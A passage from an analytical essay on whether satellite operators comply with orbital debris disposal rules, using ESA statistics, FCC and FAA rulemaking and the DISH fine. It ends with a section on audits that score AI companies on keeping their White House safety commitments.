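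More seriously, ESA's disposal figures leave out passivation, which means draining fuel and batteries so that a dead object cannot explode. ESA omits it because venting a fuel tank can look just like an ordinary manoeuvre from the ground. An operator could therefore have a perfect disposal record and still leave objects that explode on the way down. Break-ups other than collisions are currently the largest source of new debris. ESA counts about ten accidental break-ups a year, a number that has been stable for two decades, and those in 2024 added more than 3,000 catalogued fragments.

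ESA also deliberately omits who owns each object, so readers cannot see which companies or countries complied. This makes it hard to test the prediction that operators with larger stakes comply more. ESA does group satellites by mass, mission type, and whether they belong to a constellation, and comparing constellations with other satellites is the nearest substitute for that test.

All these rates are estimates, and ESA warns that they can change between editions. ESA reclassifies objects when its lifetime predictions change, and it has also changed its counting rules. For example, it gave credit for moving a satellite up and out of low Earth orbit in early editions but not in later ones. A difference of a few percentage points between two editions therefore isn't good evidence that operators changed their behavior.

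### Natural and active compliance

Suppose 100 satellites reach the end of their missions. Ninety are low enough to fall out of orbit within 25 years by themselves, and operators move five of the other ten. The headline compliance rate is 95%, but the active compliance rate, which counts only the satellites that needed to be moved, is 50%. If the norm had no effect, the headline rate would still be 90%.

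The published figures have the same problem. ESA found that 86% to 99% of satellites under 1,000 kg whose missions ended since 2020, depending on the weight class, were in orbits that met the 25-year limit naturally. Of the heavier satellites, 57% met the limit, including those that operators deliberately brought down. Only about 41% were in orbits low enough to meet it naturally.

ESA's more detailed breakdown gives the share of satellites in each weight class that behaved in each way.

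| Mass | Low enough, not moved | Low enough, moved anyway | Too high, moved down in time | Steered into the atmosphere | Tried but fell short | No attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 86.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 40.0% | 51.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 4% | 39% |

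ESA also publishes a success rate that excludes satellites which complied without maneuvering. Over the past decade, between 20% and 85% of the remaining satellites attempted to comply, depending on the year, and between 5% and 85% succeeded. The trend is upward. The top of the success range was 75% in ESA's 2025 edition, so the newest year of data is probably the best so far.

ESA's breakdown by mass suggests that the 85% rate mostly reflects satellites that were already low enough to comply, although ESA describes these satellites as being in orbits that do not comply. Among satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg, 40.0% complied without ever moving. Of the remaining 60.1%, most complied (52.0% of the whole class), which is a success rate of 87%. But nearly all of those that complied (51.0% of the class) were already low enough before their operators moved them.

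Only 8.7% of the class were plainly too high and needed to move, and 0.7% of the class did so in time, a success rate of 8%. The rate would be 11% if all the satellites that operators steered into the atmosphere had also been too high, which the data does not show. For satellites over 1,000 kg, the same calculation gives 12% to 26%.

When ESA projects the debris population, it assumes a 15% disposal rate for satellites outside constellations, based on missions that ended since 2017.

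Moving a satellite that was already low enough uses fuel, but it reduces the time the dead satellite spends in the path of others. The 25-year rule didn't require the move, though, so it is poor evidence that operators obey the rule when doing so requires a sacrifice.

Some operators may have chosen low orbits because of the rule. Lemmens, Letizia and colleagues (2026) observed in *Zero Debris Introduction* that the most popular orbits now have lifetimes below 25 years "by selection". An operator who chose 500 km instead of 800 km partly to satisfy the rule would appear in the data as naturally compliant, even though the norm had changed its behaviour. But that operator might equally have wanted a cheaper launch or a faster connection, and tracking data cannot show the motive. The rate among satellites that had to move leaves out any satellites placed in low orbits to comply, so it probably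 understates the norm's effect, while the headline rate certainly overstates it.

Even so, the record supports the prediction that companies are more likely to keep a promise when doing so requires little sacrifice. The main reservation is that heavy satellites often work for many years, so some that retired in 2021 may have been designed before the 2002 guidelines, with no fuel set aside for disposal.

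### The 5-year limit

ESA adopted a 5-year limit for its own projects in 2023 and now measures all operators against both limits. Under the 5-year limit, compliance among satellites whose missions ended since 2020 falls from 99% to 92% for those under 10 kg, from 88% to 67% between 10 and 100 kg, from 92% to 88% between 100 and 1,000 kg, and from 57% to 40% over 1,000 kg.

The drop is largest among satellites of 10 to 100 kg, which rarely change orbit at the end of their missions. Many of them evidently operate at altitudes where air drag takes between 5 and 25 years to bring them down. The drop is small among satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg because most of them fly low, move to a lower orbit, or both.

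Excluding satellites that complied without maneuvering, between 5% and 65% met the 5-year limit in individual years of the past decade, compared with up to 85% for the 25-year limit. Most of these satellites launched before anyone asked their operators to meet the shorter limit, so the 5-year figures measure how many would have met it and are weak evidence of how operators respond to a stricter rule.

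### Rocket stages

Rocket stages, in contrast, have a good record, in large part because operators deliberately dispose of them. An upper stage finishes its job within hours of launch, when its engine and guidance usually still work. Depending on the year, operators tried to meet the 25-year limit for 50% to 95% of the stages left in orbits that were too high, and succeeded for 45% to 90%. According to ESA, the rate rose steadily and is now levelling off. Under the 5-year limit, operators succeeded for 30% to 80%.

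Operators now dispose of more than 65% of rocket stages by steering them into the atmosphere, up from about 10% ten years ago. Controlled re-entries outnumbered uncontrolled ones for the first time in 2024, and did so again in 2025. A controlled re-entry needs a deliberate engine burn, so drag alone cannot explain the rise. This increase is among the clearest signs of active compliance in low orbit, although ESA links part of it to companies that launch large constellations.

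ESA (2025) put compliance for rocket stages, including those in low orbits, at about 90% under the 25-year limit and about 80% under the 5-year limit. The 10% that miss the 25-year limit matter a great deal because stages are large. In a count of objects, an abandoned stage of several tonnes adds no more than a dead satellite the size of a shoebox.

### Geostationary orbit

Geostationary orbit gives the clearest test of compliance because there is no air drag to remove satellites. A satellite leaves only if its operator saves enough fuel to raise it at the end of its life, and that fuel could otherwise have kept it in service for longer.

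ESA counts a disposal as successful if the satellite climbs as far as the IADC's formula requires and enters a nearly circular orbit, or if it will otherwise stay out of the protected geostationary zone for 100 years. Over the past decade, 85% to 100% of retiring satellites attempted this each year, and 70% to 90% succeeded. The success rate has risen toward a plateau, with poor years in 2015 and 2022. Few geostationary satellites retire each year, so two or three failures can lower the rate noticeably.

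Most operators in geostationary orbit give up fuel to clear the way for others, which counts against the simple claim that operators drop any promise that costs money. Active compliance there is several times the 15% that ESA uses for satellites in low orbit outside constellations. The fuel may be worth little compared with what the satellite has earned, and the operators all depend on one narrow ring, so they share a strong interest in keeping it usable.

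Satellites from earlier failures are still in the ring. In 2025, about 200 uncontrolled satellites were swinging back and forth around two points where gravity traps them, out of roughly 1,870 that ESA classified near the ring.

### Constellations and the rise in the headline rate

ESA identifies 26 constellations, which it defines as groups of at least 20 satellites with a common purpose, launched on more than two occasions over more than a year. Their low orbits give them a natural compliance rate of almost 90%. They also dominate the 100 to 1,000 kg class, so they presumably account for most of the satellites that lowered their orbits without needing to.

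A few large constellations can greatly change the global compliance rate even if other operators behave as before. Suppose that 100 satellites retire in a year. Forty fall out of orbit by the deadline on their own, and operators move nine of the other 60 to comply, so the compliance rate is 49%. A few years later, those operators do the same, but a new constellation also retires 400 satellites from low orbit, all of which comply. The rate rises to 90% (449 of 500), although operators again abandon 51 satellites in high orbits.

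The numbers above are invented, but they help explain how official accounts could change so much in six years. In January 2020 J.-C. Liou, chief scientist of NASA's Orbital Debris Program Office, estimated that global compliance with the 25-year rule was below 50%, according to SpaceNews. That May he told a webinar that it was "far less than 50 percent", SatNews reported. ESA had found in 2019 that only 15 to 25% of the satellites too high to fall naturally within 25 years attempted to comply.

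Liou said the exact rate is complicated, partly because it is often unclear when a satellite stops working. His figure and ESA's current ones may not count the same objects, so the difference between them does not measure progress. Still, the low rates of 2019 match the bottom of the range in ESA's latest edition, and the rates at the top come from years when constellations retired many satellites.

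Some of the improvement came from satellites that had to act to comply. One company removed its communications constellation from low orbit between 2018 and 2019, and ESA noted a visible increase in successful disposals in the global figures as a result. The rise in controlled re-entries of rocket stages is also a real improvement.

Constellations comply more often than other satellites, which fits the prediction that operators with larger stakes comply more. But constellations also fly lower, which could explain the difference, and ESA's published rates do not compare large and small operators at the same altitude. The satellites that moved down from orbits that already met the rule are better evidence, because their operators used fuel when they didn't have to. Those operators may have had other reasons, though, such as making room for replacements.

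### Whether these rates are enough

The results of older simulations were fairly hopeful. In his January 2020 talk, reported by SpaceNews, Liou presented NASA projections of debris over 200 years. Debris would grow by 330% if no satellite complied with the 25-year rule, by 110% with 90% compliance, and by 100% with 90% compliance under a 5-year rule.

Liou called the extra gain from the 5-year rule statistically not very meaningful and pointed out that it would cost operators more. He argued that the problem was poor compliance with the existing rule. The simulations by Iacomino and colleagues supported this view. In NASA's projections, however, debris still doubled with 90% compliance, and satellites that had to move to comply have never reached that rate.

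ESA now summarises the long-term outlook in a risk index. For each object, the index multiplies the probability of a catastrophic collision by the severity of the consequences:

risk = probability × severity

An object's probability of collision depends on its size and on how much debris crosses its orbit. To measure how severe a collision would be, ESA simulates the resulting cloud of fragments and adds up the collision risk it would create for a representative set of working satellites over 25 years. The calculation covers 100 years for each object and includes the chance that its operator disposes of it.

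ESA's *Sounding the alarm* (2025) gives a total of 1 as the proposed threshold for a sustainable environment. This corresponds to a future in which launches continue at their 2014 rate, before the large constellations, and 90% of satellites meet the 25-year rule. Actual behaviour in 2014 implied a total of about 3, and by 2025 that had risen to about 4.

In May 2026, ESA repeated the figure of four times the threshold, but that projection started from the January 2025 population, and ESA said it would update the projection. ESA also acknowledges that any choice of threshold is subjective. If NASA's older projections are roughly right, even the threshold value of 1 would allow debris to grow considerably.

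In its September update, ESA (2026) reported that the long-term effect of current activities had worsened by an order of magnitude in a single year. It now projects runaway growth in the numbers of objects and collisions in low orbit. The index rose from about 4 to 50, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟太空總署警告* (林, 2026). Ruher (2026) explained in *Bientôt une catastrophe en orbite* that ESA had also shortened its projections from 200 years to 100 because the orbital environment is changing so fast.

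The index concerns the distant future, so this rise does not mean that satellites face ten times as much danger today. Once a simulation includes a runaway effect, modest changes in launch rates can produce enormous changes in the result. The shorter horizon and ESA's revised modelling also make 4 and 50 hard to compare directly. It is less doubtful that the outlook has worsened, because ESA attributes the deterioration to continued growth in traffic, and halving the number of years should by itself have lowered the index by leaving less time for collisions.

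Compliance and risk can rise together because the number of satellites has grown quickly. There were about 2,200 active satellites in May 2020, according to Samson, and about 11,000 by the end of 2024, according to ESA. If the number retiring each year also grew fivefold while the share breaking the rule fell from 50% to 20%, twice as many satellites would break it each year. In 2025 operators launched about ten satellites a day, while just over three intact satellites or rocket stages came down a day.

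Complying now also does not reduce the risk from objects that operators abandoned decades ago. In ESA's May edition, inactive objects accounted for about 96% of the current risk index. Rocket stages made up 65% and dead satellites about 30%, while constellations contributed 3%. The 3% figure depends on the assumption that operators will successfully dispose of 90% of their active satellites. Risk is most concentrated at around 850 km, well above the crowded altitudes where most constellations fly.

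A high average is therefore not enough, as the economic models predicted. ESA considers 90% a minimum and says disposal rates need to approach 100% soon. It also wants companies or agencies to remove old objects.

The harm done by satellites that fail to leave orbit depends mostly on altitude. A constellation of 10,000 satellites that each work for five years would retire 2,000 a year, and if 90% of those left orbit successfully, 200 a year would remain. At 500 km, air drag would remove them within several years, so the number of dead satellites would level off. At 1,200 km, they would stay for a thousand years or more, and 2,000 would build up in a decade.

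## What raised compliance in orbit, and where enforcement fails

Compliance with the disposal limits has risen since 2019, but the rise alone does not show which rules, contracts or promises had an effect. Governments wrote the limits into licences and ESA into contracts. Over the same years, companies launched large fleets into low orbits, which would have raised compliance anyway.

Isolating a rule's effect requires a comparison group of satellites the rule did not cover. Suppose a country adopts a disposal rule and compliance among its operators rises from 50% to 80%. If compliance among everyone else rose from 50% to 75% over the same years, the rule probably added about 5 points, not 30. The two groups must also fly at similar altitudes, or the comparison mostly measures air drag. ESA does not break down its published rates by owner, so they cannot be used for this test.

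Timing also makes it hard to judge the effect of the American 5-year rule, which has covered new launches since September 2024. A satellite launched in 2025 for a five-year mission would retire in 2030 and have until 2035 to come down. If disposal improves before 2030, the rule can be the cause only where operators acted early.

The grades below are therefore judgements about thin evidence. A mechanism scores higher if operators gave something up and other explanations are weak.

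| Mechanism | Why operators might respond | Best evidence of changed conduct | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest of large fleets | Their own satellites share the orbit | Operators lower satellites that already meet the limit | Moderate |
| Licence conditions | They cannot launch or operate without a licence | Most geostationary operators climb as required, but they also want a clear ring | Weak to moderate |
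| Procurement terms | The customer pays for disposal and can insist on it | A few disposals by ESA itself | Weak |
| Threat of a new rule | Early action may prevent the rule or ease the change | One company left fewer rocket stages in orbit while a rule was pending | Weak |
| Fines | Breaking a licence costs money | One small fine | Weak |
| Published statistics | Customers and officials may notice | Companies answer criticism, with no measured effect on disposal | Weak |
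| Zero Debris Charter | Signatories have made a public promise | None yet | None |
| Disposal bonds and fees | Operators save or recover money by disposing | Economic models only | Untested |

### Large fleets and low orbits

Operators of large satellite fleets have to avoid collisions every day. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made about 300,000 manoeuvres in 2025 to avoid other satellites and debris, according to New Scientist figures quoted by ProPublica. A cleaner orbit reduces the number of manoeuvres the company has to make.

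In January 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from roughly 550 km to 480 km during the year. The 25-year limit does not explain the move, because a dead satellite at 550 km already reenters well within that time. According to ESA, operators across the industry also lowered about half of all retiring satellites between 100 and 1,000 kg, even though these were already low enough to comply.

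An operator may fly its satellites low because launches are cheaper and connections faster, but neither benefit explains why it would spend fuel lowering a satellite that has finished working. The more plausible motives are protecting the rest of its fleet and making room for replacements.

But self-interest gives such companies little reason to deal with derelicts at other altitudes, and it does little to restrain an operator with a single satellite.

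### Licence conditions in France and the United States

A government can refuse permission to launch or operate, which is a much heavier penalty than most fines. Under France's Space Operations Act of 2008, French operators and anyone launching from French territory need an authorisation, and the French space agency, CNES, checks the technical plans first. Regulations under the act turned disposal from a guideline into a legal duty. The checks come before launch, when a company can still change the design and has the most to lose from a refusal.

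The law can require a working disposal system, but the system can still fail in flight. Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, which launches from French Guiana, has an upper-stage engine that can restart and steer the stage into the atmosphere. On the first flight, in July 2024, an auxiliary power unit failed and the stage stayed in orbit. ESA's published rates cannot show whether the law raised compliance.

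In the United States, the main regulator of commercial satellites is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose core power is over radio. According to The Space Review, it concluded in 2004 that its authority also covered debris. Its rule for geostationary satellites turned the IADC's formula for the final climb into law almost unchanged. For low Earth orbit, the FCC went further and adopted the 5-year rule in 2022. The rule, which the FCC (2024) later put into effect, requires satellites relying on uncontrolled re-entry to come down "as soon as practicable" and within five years of the end of the mission.

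The best sign that licence conditions work is the good record of satellite disposal in geostationary orbit. But operators there also share an interest in keeping the orbit usable, and we can't tell from published disposal rates how much of the record is due to licences.

### What American applicants must now certify

In July 2026, the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* rewrote the agency's satellite rules, creating a new rulebook, Part 100, intended to speed up licensing. Under its "default to yes" approach, if an application meets the published criteria, the FCC presumes that granting it serves the public.

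Applicants for satellites outside geostationary orbit must state whether they will meet a list of criteria. Those that bear most directly on debris are:

- They will design and operate each satellite to leave orbit within five years of the end of its mission, by re-entering the atmosphere.
- Disposal of each satellite will have at least a 90% chance of success.
- Each satellite will have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an object of 10 cm or more during its time in orbit.
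- The chance that small debris disables a satellite and prevents its disposal will be at most 1 in 100.
- Operators will remove stored energy at the end of the satellite's life, for example by venting fuel and discharging batteries.

An applicant that cannot certify one of these can still get a licence, but it must explain why it cannot, and must request a waiver if its plan would break a rule.

The collision limit applies to each satellite, so the permitted total grows with the fleet. If *N* satellites each have a collision probability *p*, the expected number of collisions is

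*N* × *p*

If each satellite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collision, the maximum allowed, the expected number of collisions would be 0.1 for a fleet of 100 and 10 for a fleet of 10,000. Actual risk should be lower, and the FCC lets operators count it as zero while a satellite can maneuver effectively to avoid collisions. But the calculation shows why NASA suggested extra criteria for large constellations, under which satellites would descend under power and keep avoiding collisions until they reached a very low altitude, such as 250 km. The FCC declined to adopt these criteria for now because neither agency had defined a large constellation, and it asked for further comments.

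The FCC also softened the wording of the 5-year certification. Its draft had asked applicants to certify that their satellites *will* leave orbit in time. Amazon and Telesat, a Canadian operator, objected that nobody can guarantee future events, so the final version covers how companies design and operate their satellites. The binding rule on disposal has a similar exception for when a satellite's components fail catastrophically.

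The objection is reasonable because an operator cannot steer a satellite that has stopped responding, but operators do choose how reliable a satellite is and how high it flies. If a failure at 1,200 km costs them nothing, they have less reason to test the satellite at a lower altitude first or to pay someone to remove it. A stricter rule would hold them responsible for the failure whatever its cause, as a factory may have to clean up an accidental spill.

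Every applicant must submit a debris plan and follow it once licensed. But the FCC can grant the licence without reviewing the plan first, and an applicant can get a conditional licence and supply the plan later. Verizon warned that relying on certifications could let more errors through. The FCC answered that the public can examine the filings, that applicants sign under penalty of perjury, and that false statements put their licences at risk.

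That answer is more convincing for a company that needs permission for thousands more satellites, because it has good reason to keep its record clean. A company whose only satellite is running out of fuel has much less to lose. France, by contrast, checks before launch, which makes the process slower.

Public comment led the FCC to correct one error in the rewrite. NASA pointed out that the draft appeared to drop the debris requirements for geostationary satellites, and the FCC restored them, calling the omission inadvertent.

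### Sharing position data

Part 100 also requires operators to share ephemeris data, which are tables of where a satellite is and where it will be. Radar can track a satellite but cannot detect a manoeuvre that is still only planned. Under the new rules, operators must send their predicted positions, with a measure of the uncertainty, to the US military's 18th Space Defense Squadron and to at least one tracking service that the FCC has identified. They must also name someone who is reachable at any hour and can decide on a manoeuvre.

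The FCC has not yet decided how often satellite operators must send updates. For now it only encourages them to do so every eight hours in low Earth orbit and once a day above it. NASA had recommended requiring three updates a day at or below 500 km, and SpaceX had proposed something similar with a 750 km cutoff. Manifest Space, another commenter, wanted one update per second below 4,000 km.

No commenter opposed data sharing outright. This fits the prediction that companies most readily accept obligations that require little of them, particularly ones that protect their own satellites. Better data should prevent some collisions between working satellites, but dead satellites cannot move out of the way, so sharing does not replace disposal.

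Operators with satellites outside geostationary orbit must also report twice a year how many close approaches they identified, how many satellites they took out of service or held back from deployment, and how many re-entered. NASA wanted the reports to also cover draining of stored energy, end-of-life activities and releases of debris. The FCC decided against this for now, citing the burden on companies, and asked whether it should add disposal failures later. Data on disposal failures would be the most useful for judging the 5-year rule, because it would link each failure to a named operator.

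### Contracts, publicity and the Zero Debris Charter

A customer can demand disposal even where the law does not. ESA applies its 2023 standard, which includes the 5-year limit, through its contracts with the companies that build its satellites. The builder knows the requirement from the start and can include the cost of fuel and backup systems in its price. Few satellites designed under the standard have retired, so it is too early to judge the standard by their disposal record.

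Two older ESA satellites show what an agency's own policy can and cannot achieve. In 2011 ESA used the remaining fuel of ERS-2, an Earth-observation satellite launched in 1995, to lower it from about 785 km to about 570 km. It re-entered in February 2024. Its successor Envisat, which weighs about eight tonnes, stopped responding in April 2012 near ERS-2's original altitude and is still in orbit. ESA had the same guidelines in both cases, but it lowered ERS-2 while the satellite still worked.

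If published statistics raise compliance, they do so through reputation. ESA's annual reports put little pressure on any one operator because they don't name operators. When ProPublica asked about rocket stages that American companies had abandoned, SpaceX pointed to its own counts for 2024 and 2025. Naming companies can evidently get them to explain themselves, but it is harder to establish whether it also gets them to burn more fuel to dispose of rocket stages.

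The Zero Debris Charter, which ESA helped to launch in 2023, is a non-binding pledge by governments, companies and other organisations to work towards producing no new debris by 2030. Its shared targets include a 99% success rate for clearing the busy orbits, compared with 90% in the IADC guidelines. There is no penalty for missing them. It will also be hard to judge the charter's effect by comparing signatories with other operators. Operators with good records have the least to fear from signing, so if signatories do better in 2030, it may be because they were already better in 2023.

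### The first debris fine

The United States issued its first fine for orbital debris to DISH, a satellite television company, after its satellite EchoStar-7 had retired. DISH had received authorisation in 2002 to operate the satellite in geostationary orbit. Its debris plan, as later modified, was to save enough fuel to raise the satellite at least 300 km above that orbit, according to US slides presented to the UN and published by UNOOSA.

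DISH planned to do this in May 2022. Payload's *FCC Fines Dish Over Satellite Left in Orbit* explains that the company realised in February that the fuel was too low. The satellite climbed only 122 km, about half of the IADC's 235 km minimum before the allowance for sunlight. The FCC (2023) announced a settlement in October 2023 in which DISH admitted liability, agreed to a compliance plan and paid $150,000.

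The amount is small. It is less than one year's charge on a single satellite under the fee that Rao and colleagues calculated for 2040. A fine deters a deliberate violation only if

*probability of punishment × fine > gain from the violation*

Suppose a satellite earns $2 million a month, and the fuel reserved for its disposal would keep it working for another three months. The operator gains $6 million by using that fuel for service. Even if punishment were certain, a $150,000 fine would have to be 40 times larger to remove that gain. The earnings here are invented, but a fine of that size would deter only an operator with very little to gain from skipping disposal.

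DISH seems to have misjudged its fuel rather than decided to ignore the plan. A fine can still persuade operators to keep a larger reserve in such cases. The admission of fault may matter more than the money. Payload noted that the admission could expose DISH to financial liability if the satellite caused damage. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage in orbit only if it, or those for whom it is responsible, were at fault, which is usually hard to prove.

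The fine shows that the FCC will treat a disposal plan as an enforceable promise, even two decades after the operator received its licence. A single fine cannot show a deterrent effect, and no surge in disposals can be traced to it.

### A bond for launching, but none for disposal

A disposal bond would avoid some of these problems. The operator would deposit money before launch and get it back when the satellite left orbit. The regulator would not have to win a case years later, and the money would still be available if the company had gone bankrupt. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on such bonds, and on making operators compensate the government for claims against it.

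Part 100 contains a bond, but for a different purpose. Companies that want priority in certain radio bands must post $10 million, to discourage them from reserving spectrum for satellites they may never launch. The amount falls as they deploy:

*B* = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × *D*/(0.9*A*)

*A* is the number of satellites authorised and *D* is the number deployed. A company with permission for 1,000 satellites owes a bond of $5 million after deploying 450 and nothing after deploying 900. The company gets its bond back by deploying satellites, regardless of what happens to them when they retire.

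The same formula could reward disposal if *D* counted satellites safely removed. That would tie up money for much longer, and small companies might struggle to raise it. A flat $10 million bond would be only $1,000 per satellite for a fleet of 10,000, so a disposal bond would probably have to grow with the fleet. No operator's record yet shows how companies would respond.

### Borders, state operators and anti-satellite tests

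A country's rules cover only the operators that need something from that country. The FCC has some reach abroad because foreign companies need its permission to serve American customers, and the duty to share position data applies to them too. A company that sells nothing in the United States can seek its licence from a more lenient government, but its debris would still cross the same orbits.

Regulators have even less power over governments' own satellites. The FCC does not license satellites operated by the American, Chinese or Russian governments. International law makes states responsible for their national space activities, but no international body can fine a state that ignores the debris guidelines.

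Anti-satellite tests are the clearest failures. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites at about 860 km, producing more than 3,000 catalogued fragments. Its space agency had adopted the IADC guidelines with other agencies, and those guidelines advise against such destruction. Russia destroyed a dead satellite in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Neither country was penalized under debris law.

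Another voluntary norm began in April 2022, when the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from Earth. That December, 155 countries in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. The resolution has no legal force, and China and Russia, two of the states whose restraint matters most, voted against it.

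Chinese rockets have also added debris by accident. In August 2024 the upper stage of a Long March 6A broke into hundreds of pieces at around 800 km after delivering satellites for a new internet constellation. Other operators will share the collision risk for as long as the fragments stay up.

### Upper stages and the withdrawn American rule

American companies have also left large objects in orbit. Ewan Wright, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, told ProPublica that they had abandoned 41 upper stages in the previous three years, of which 33 were still in orbit. The companies include SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but the count is not broken down by company. ULA says it disposes of its stages safely, by moving them to a graveyard orbit or steering them into the ocean.

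An abandoned stage can still meet the 25-year limit. Eight of the 41 had already come down, and others may follow in time. But stages that fall uncontrolled create a different risk, because large parts can survive re-entry. Wright and colleagues estimated a 20% to 29% chance that debris from re-entering rockets will kill at least one person over a decade. Nobody has yet died this way, though falling debris has caused minor injuries.

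The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the agency with power over commercial launches. Its *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that companies remove upper stages and other launch debris within 25 years of launch. They could steer a stage into the atmosphere, let it burn up, or move it to an acceptable disposal orbit. They would also have had to submit a disposal plan before launch.

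Industry objected to the cost and questioned the FAA's legal authority. SpaceX wrote that the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs" and overstates the benefits. In January 2026 the FAA withdrew the proposal for further study (*Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages*, 2026). Of the 40 comments the agency counted, six concerned the costs of dealing with debris and seven concerned its authority. The FAA left open the possibility of a future rule but did not commit to one. SatNews (2026) called the decision a significant victory for SpaceX and ULA.

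The legal concern deserved an answer, since a court could overturn a rule that exceeded the agency's powers. The argument about cost is harder to assess. Worldwide, about 90% of rocket stages already meet the 25-year limit, which suggests that most launches could comply cheaply. A rule would have changed the most for the remaining launches, but compliance may be expensive for them, because a rocket carrying a heavy payload to a high orbit may have no fuel left for disposal.

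In October 2026, the FAA eliminated a rolling limit meant to contain the risk to aircraft from space debris as launches increase (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*).

### Why SpaceX left fewer stages in orbit

SpaceX's record is the best evidence that companies can improve without such a rule. By its own count, the company left 13 of 134 Falcon 9 upper stages in orbit after successful missions in 2024 (9.7%), and three of 165 in 2025 (1.8%).

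If Wright's count covers the same kinds of object, 16 of the 41 are SpaceX stages from those two years, and the other 25 come from other American companies and from SpaceX launches in other years. SpaceX was therefore a major source of abandoned stages in 2024 but left few in 2025.

A change in the type of launch could explain some of the fall. Falcon 9 regularly carries Starlink satellites to low orbits, where a stage can return with little fuel. If only difficult missions left stages in orbit, and did so at an unchanged rate, the number of such missions would have had to drop by about 77% to produce these figures. That seems a large drop for one year, so a change in SpaceX's practice probably accounts for much of the improvement.

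The threat of regulation may have prompted that change. The FAA's proposal was pending throughout 2024 and 2025, so SpaceX still faced the prospect of a rule when it improved. Two facts weaken this explanation. The proposal would have allowed stages 25 years to leave orbit, a limit that a stage in a low orbit can often meet without any manoeuvre. The fall also came in 2025, when the Trump administration was already relaxing launch regulations, although SpaceX may have planned the work earlier, when a rule looked more likely.

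Self-interest fits more of the record. SpaceX owns the largest satellite fleet, which a stray rocket stage could hit, and fragments of its rockets have landed on a farm in Washington state and in a warehouse in Poland. It also supports debris rules selectively. In the Part 100 proceeding, it was among those asking the FCC for additional debris certifications and frequent position sharing, which would protect its satellites and bind its rivals. But it opposed the FAA rule, which would have made its launches more expensive.

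Voluntary restraint, meaning a sacrifice for the benefit of others, remains possible. SpaceX says it wants to eliminate the debris that Falcon leaves behind. To show a sacrifice, it would have to publish how much payload or fuel it gave up to bring the extra stages down. The last few stages may be the best test of its restraint, since they are likely to be the most expensive to remove.

The 2026 figures will help, because they cover the first year in which almost every launch took place after the FAA withdrew its proposed rule. If SpaceX again leaves only about 2% of its stages in orbit, the threat of that rule was probably not the main cause. If the share rises back towards 10% with a similar mix of missions, that would suggest it was.

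## Scored audits of AI companies' promises

No instrument can track an AI company's safeguards the way radar can track a dead satellite for decades, so researchers checking whether companies keep their promises mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. Wang and colleagues used these publications to score companies on the White House commitments, and the Future of Life Institute grades the leading developers twice a year. METR keeps a simpler record of which companies have published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul.

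### The White House audit

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company got a 1 on an indicator if they found public documents showing that it did what the excerpt describes, and a 0 otherwise. They used only what the companies had released by the end of 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI.

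Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 of them (76%). All four then settled the rest by discussion. Two people assigning 1s at random, at the audit's overall rate, would agree about half the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to full agreement. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to vague commitments that set no standard for success, such as the promise to protect children.

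The indicator on insider threats is an example of how Wang and colleagues turned a promise into a score. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers reduced this to a simpler test of whether a company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic got a 1 because its security policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. OpenAI got a 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one. Salesforce sells insider threat detection to its customers but still got a 0, because nothing showed that it uses the service for its own AI systems. Palantir, a data-analysis company that does not develop frontier models as far as the researchers knew, got a 1 by default.

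Of the 15 companies to which the test applied, only Anthropic passed. Its score of 1 means only that a programme exists, not that it is robust.

Across all 30 indicators the average score was 53% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

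| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

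Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average score was 23%, counting the points Palantir received by default. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators. Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of their defences would help a thief. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

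The 92% at the top of the table overstates compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks for marking generated sound and images to the half of the companies whose flagship models produced neither. These companies resemble satellites that fly low enough to comply without a manoeuvre. Leaving out every indicator that did not apply to a company lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%. The change is much larger for Palantir, which earned half of its 14 points on such indicators.

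### A test within the reporting commitment

The economic models predicted that companies would be more likely to keep promises that cost little and that outsiders can see being kept. The audit's low scores on security support both predictions less strongly than they appear to, because an audit that accepts only public documents will always give higher scores for promises to publish. A company that guards its model weights well could still score low if it says nothing publicly about how it does so.

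The seven indicators on public reporting largely avoid this problem because the companies had promised to publish. A missing document is therefore normally a broken promise, and outsiders can check all seven indicators equally easily. All 16 companies described what their models can do, and 15 listed uses they forbid. Only five reported tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons, and only five reported the results of adversarial testing.

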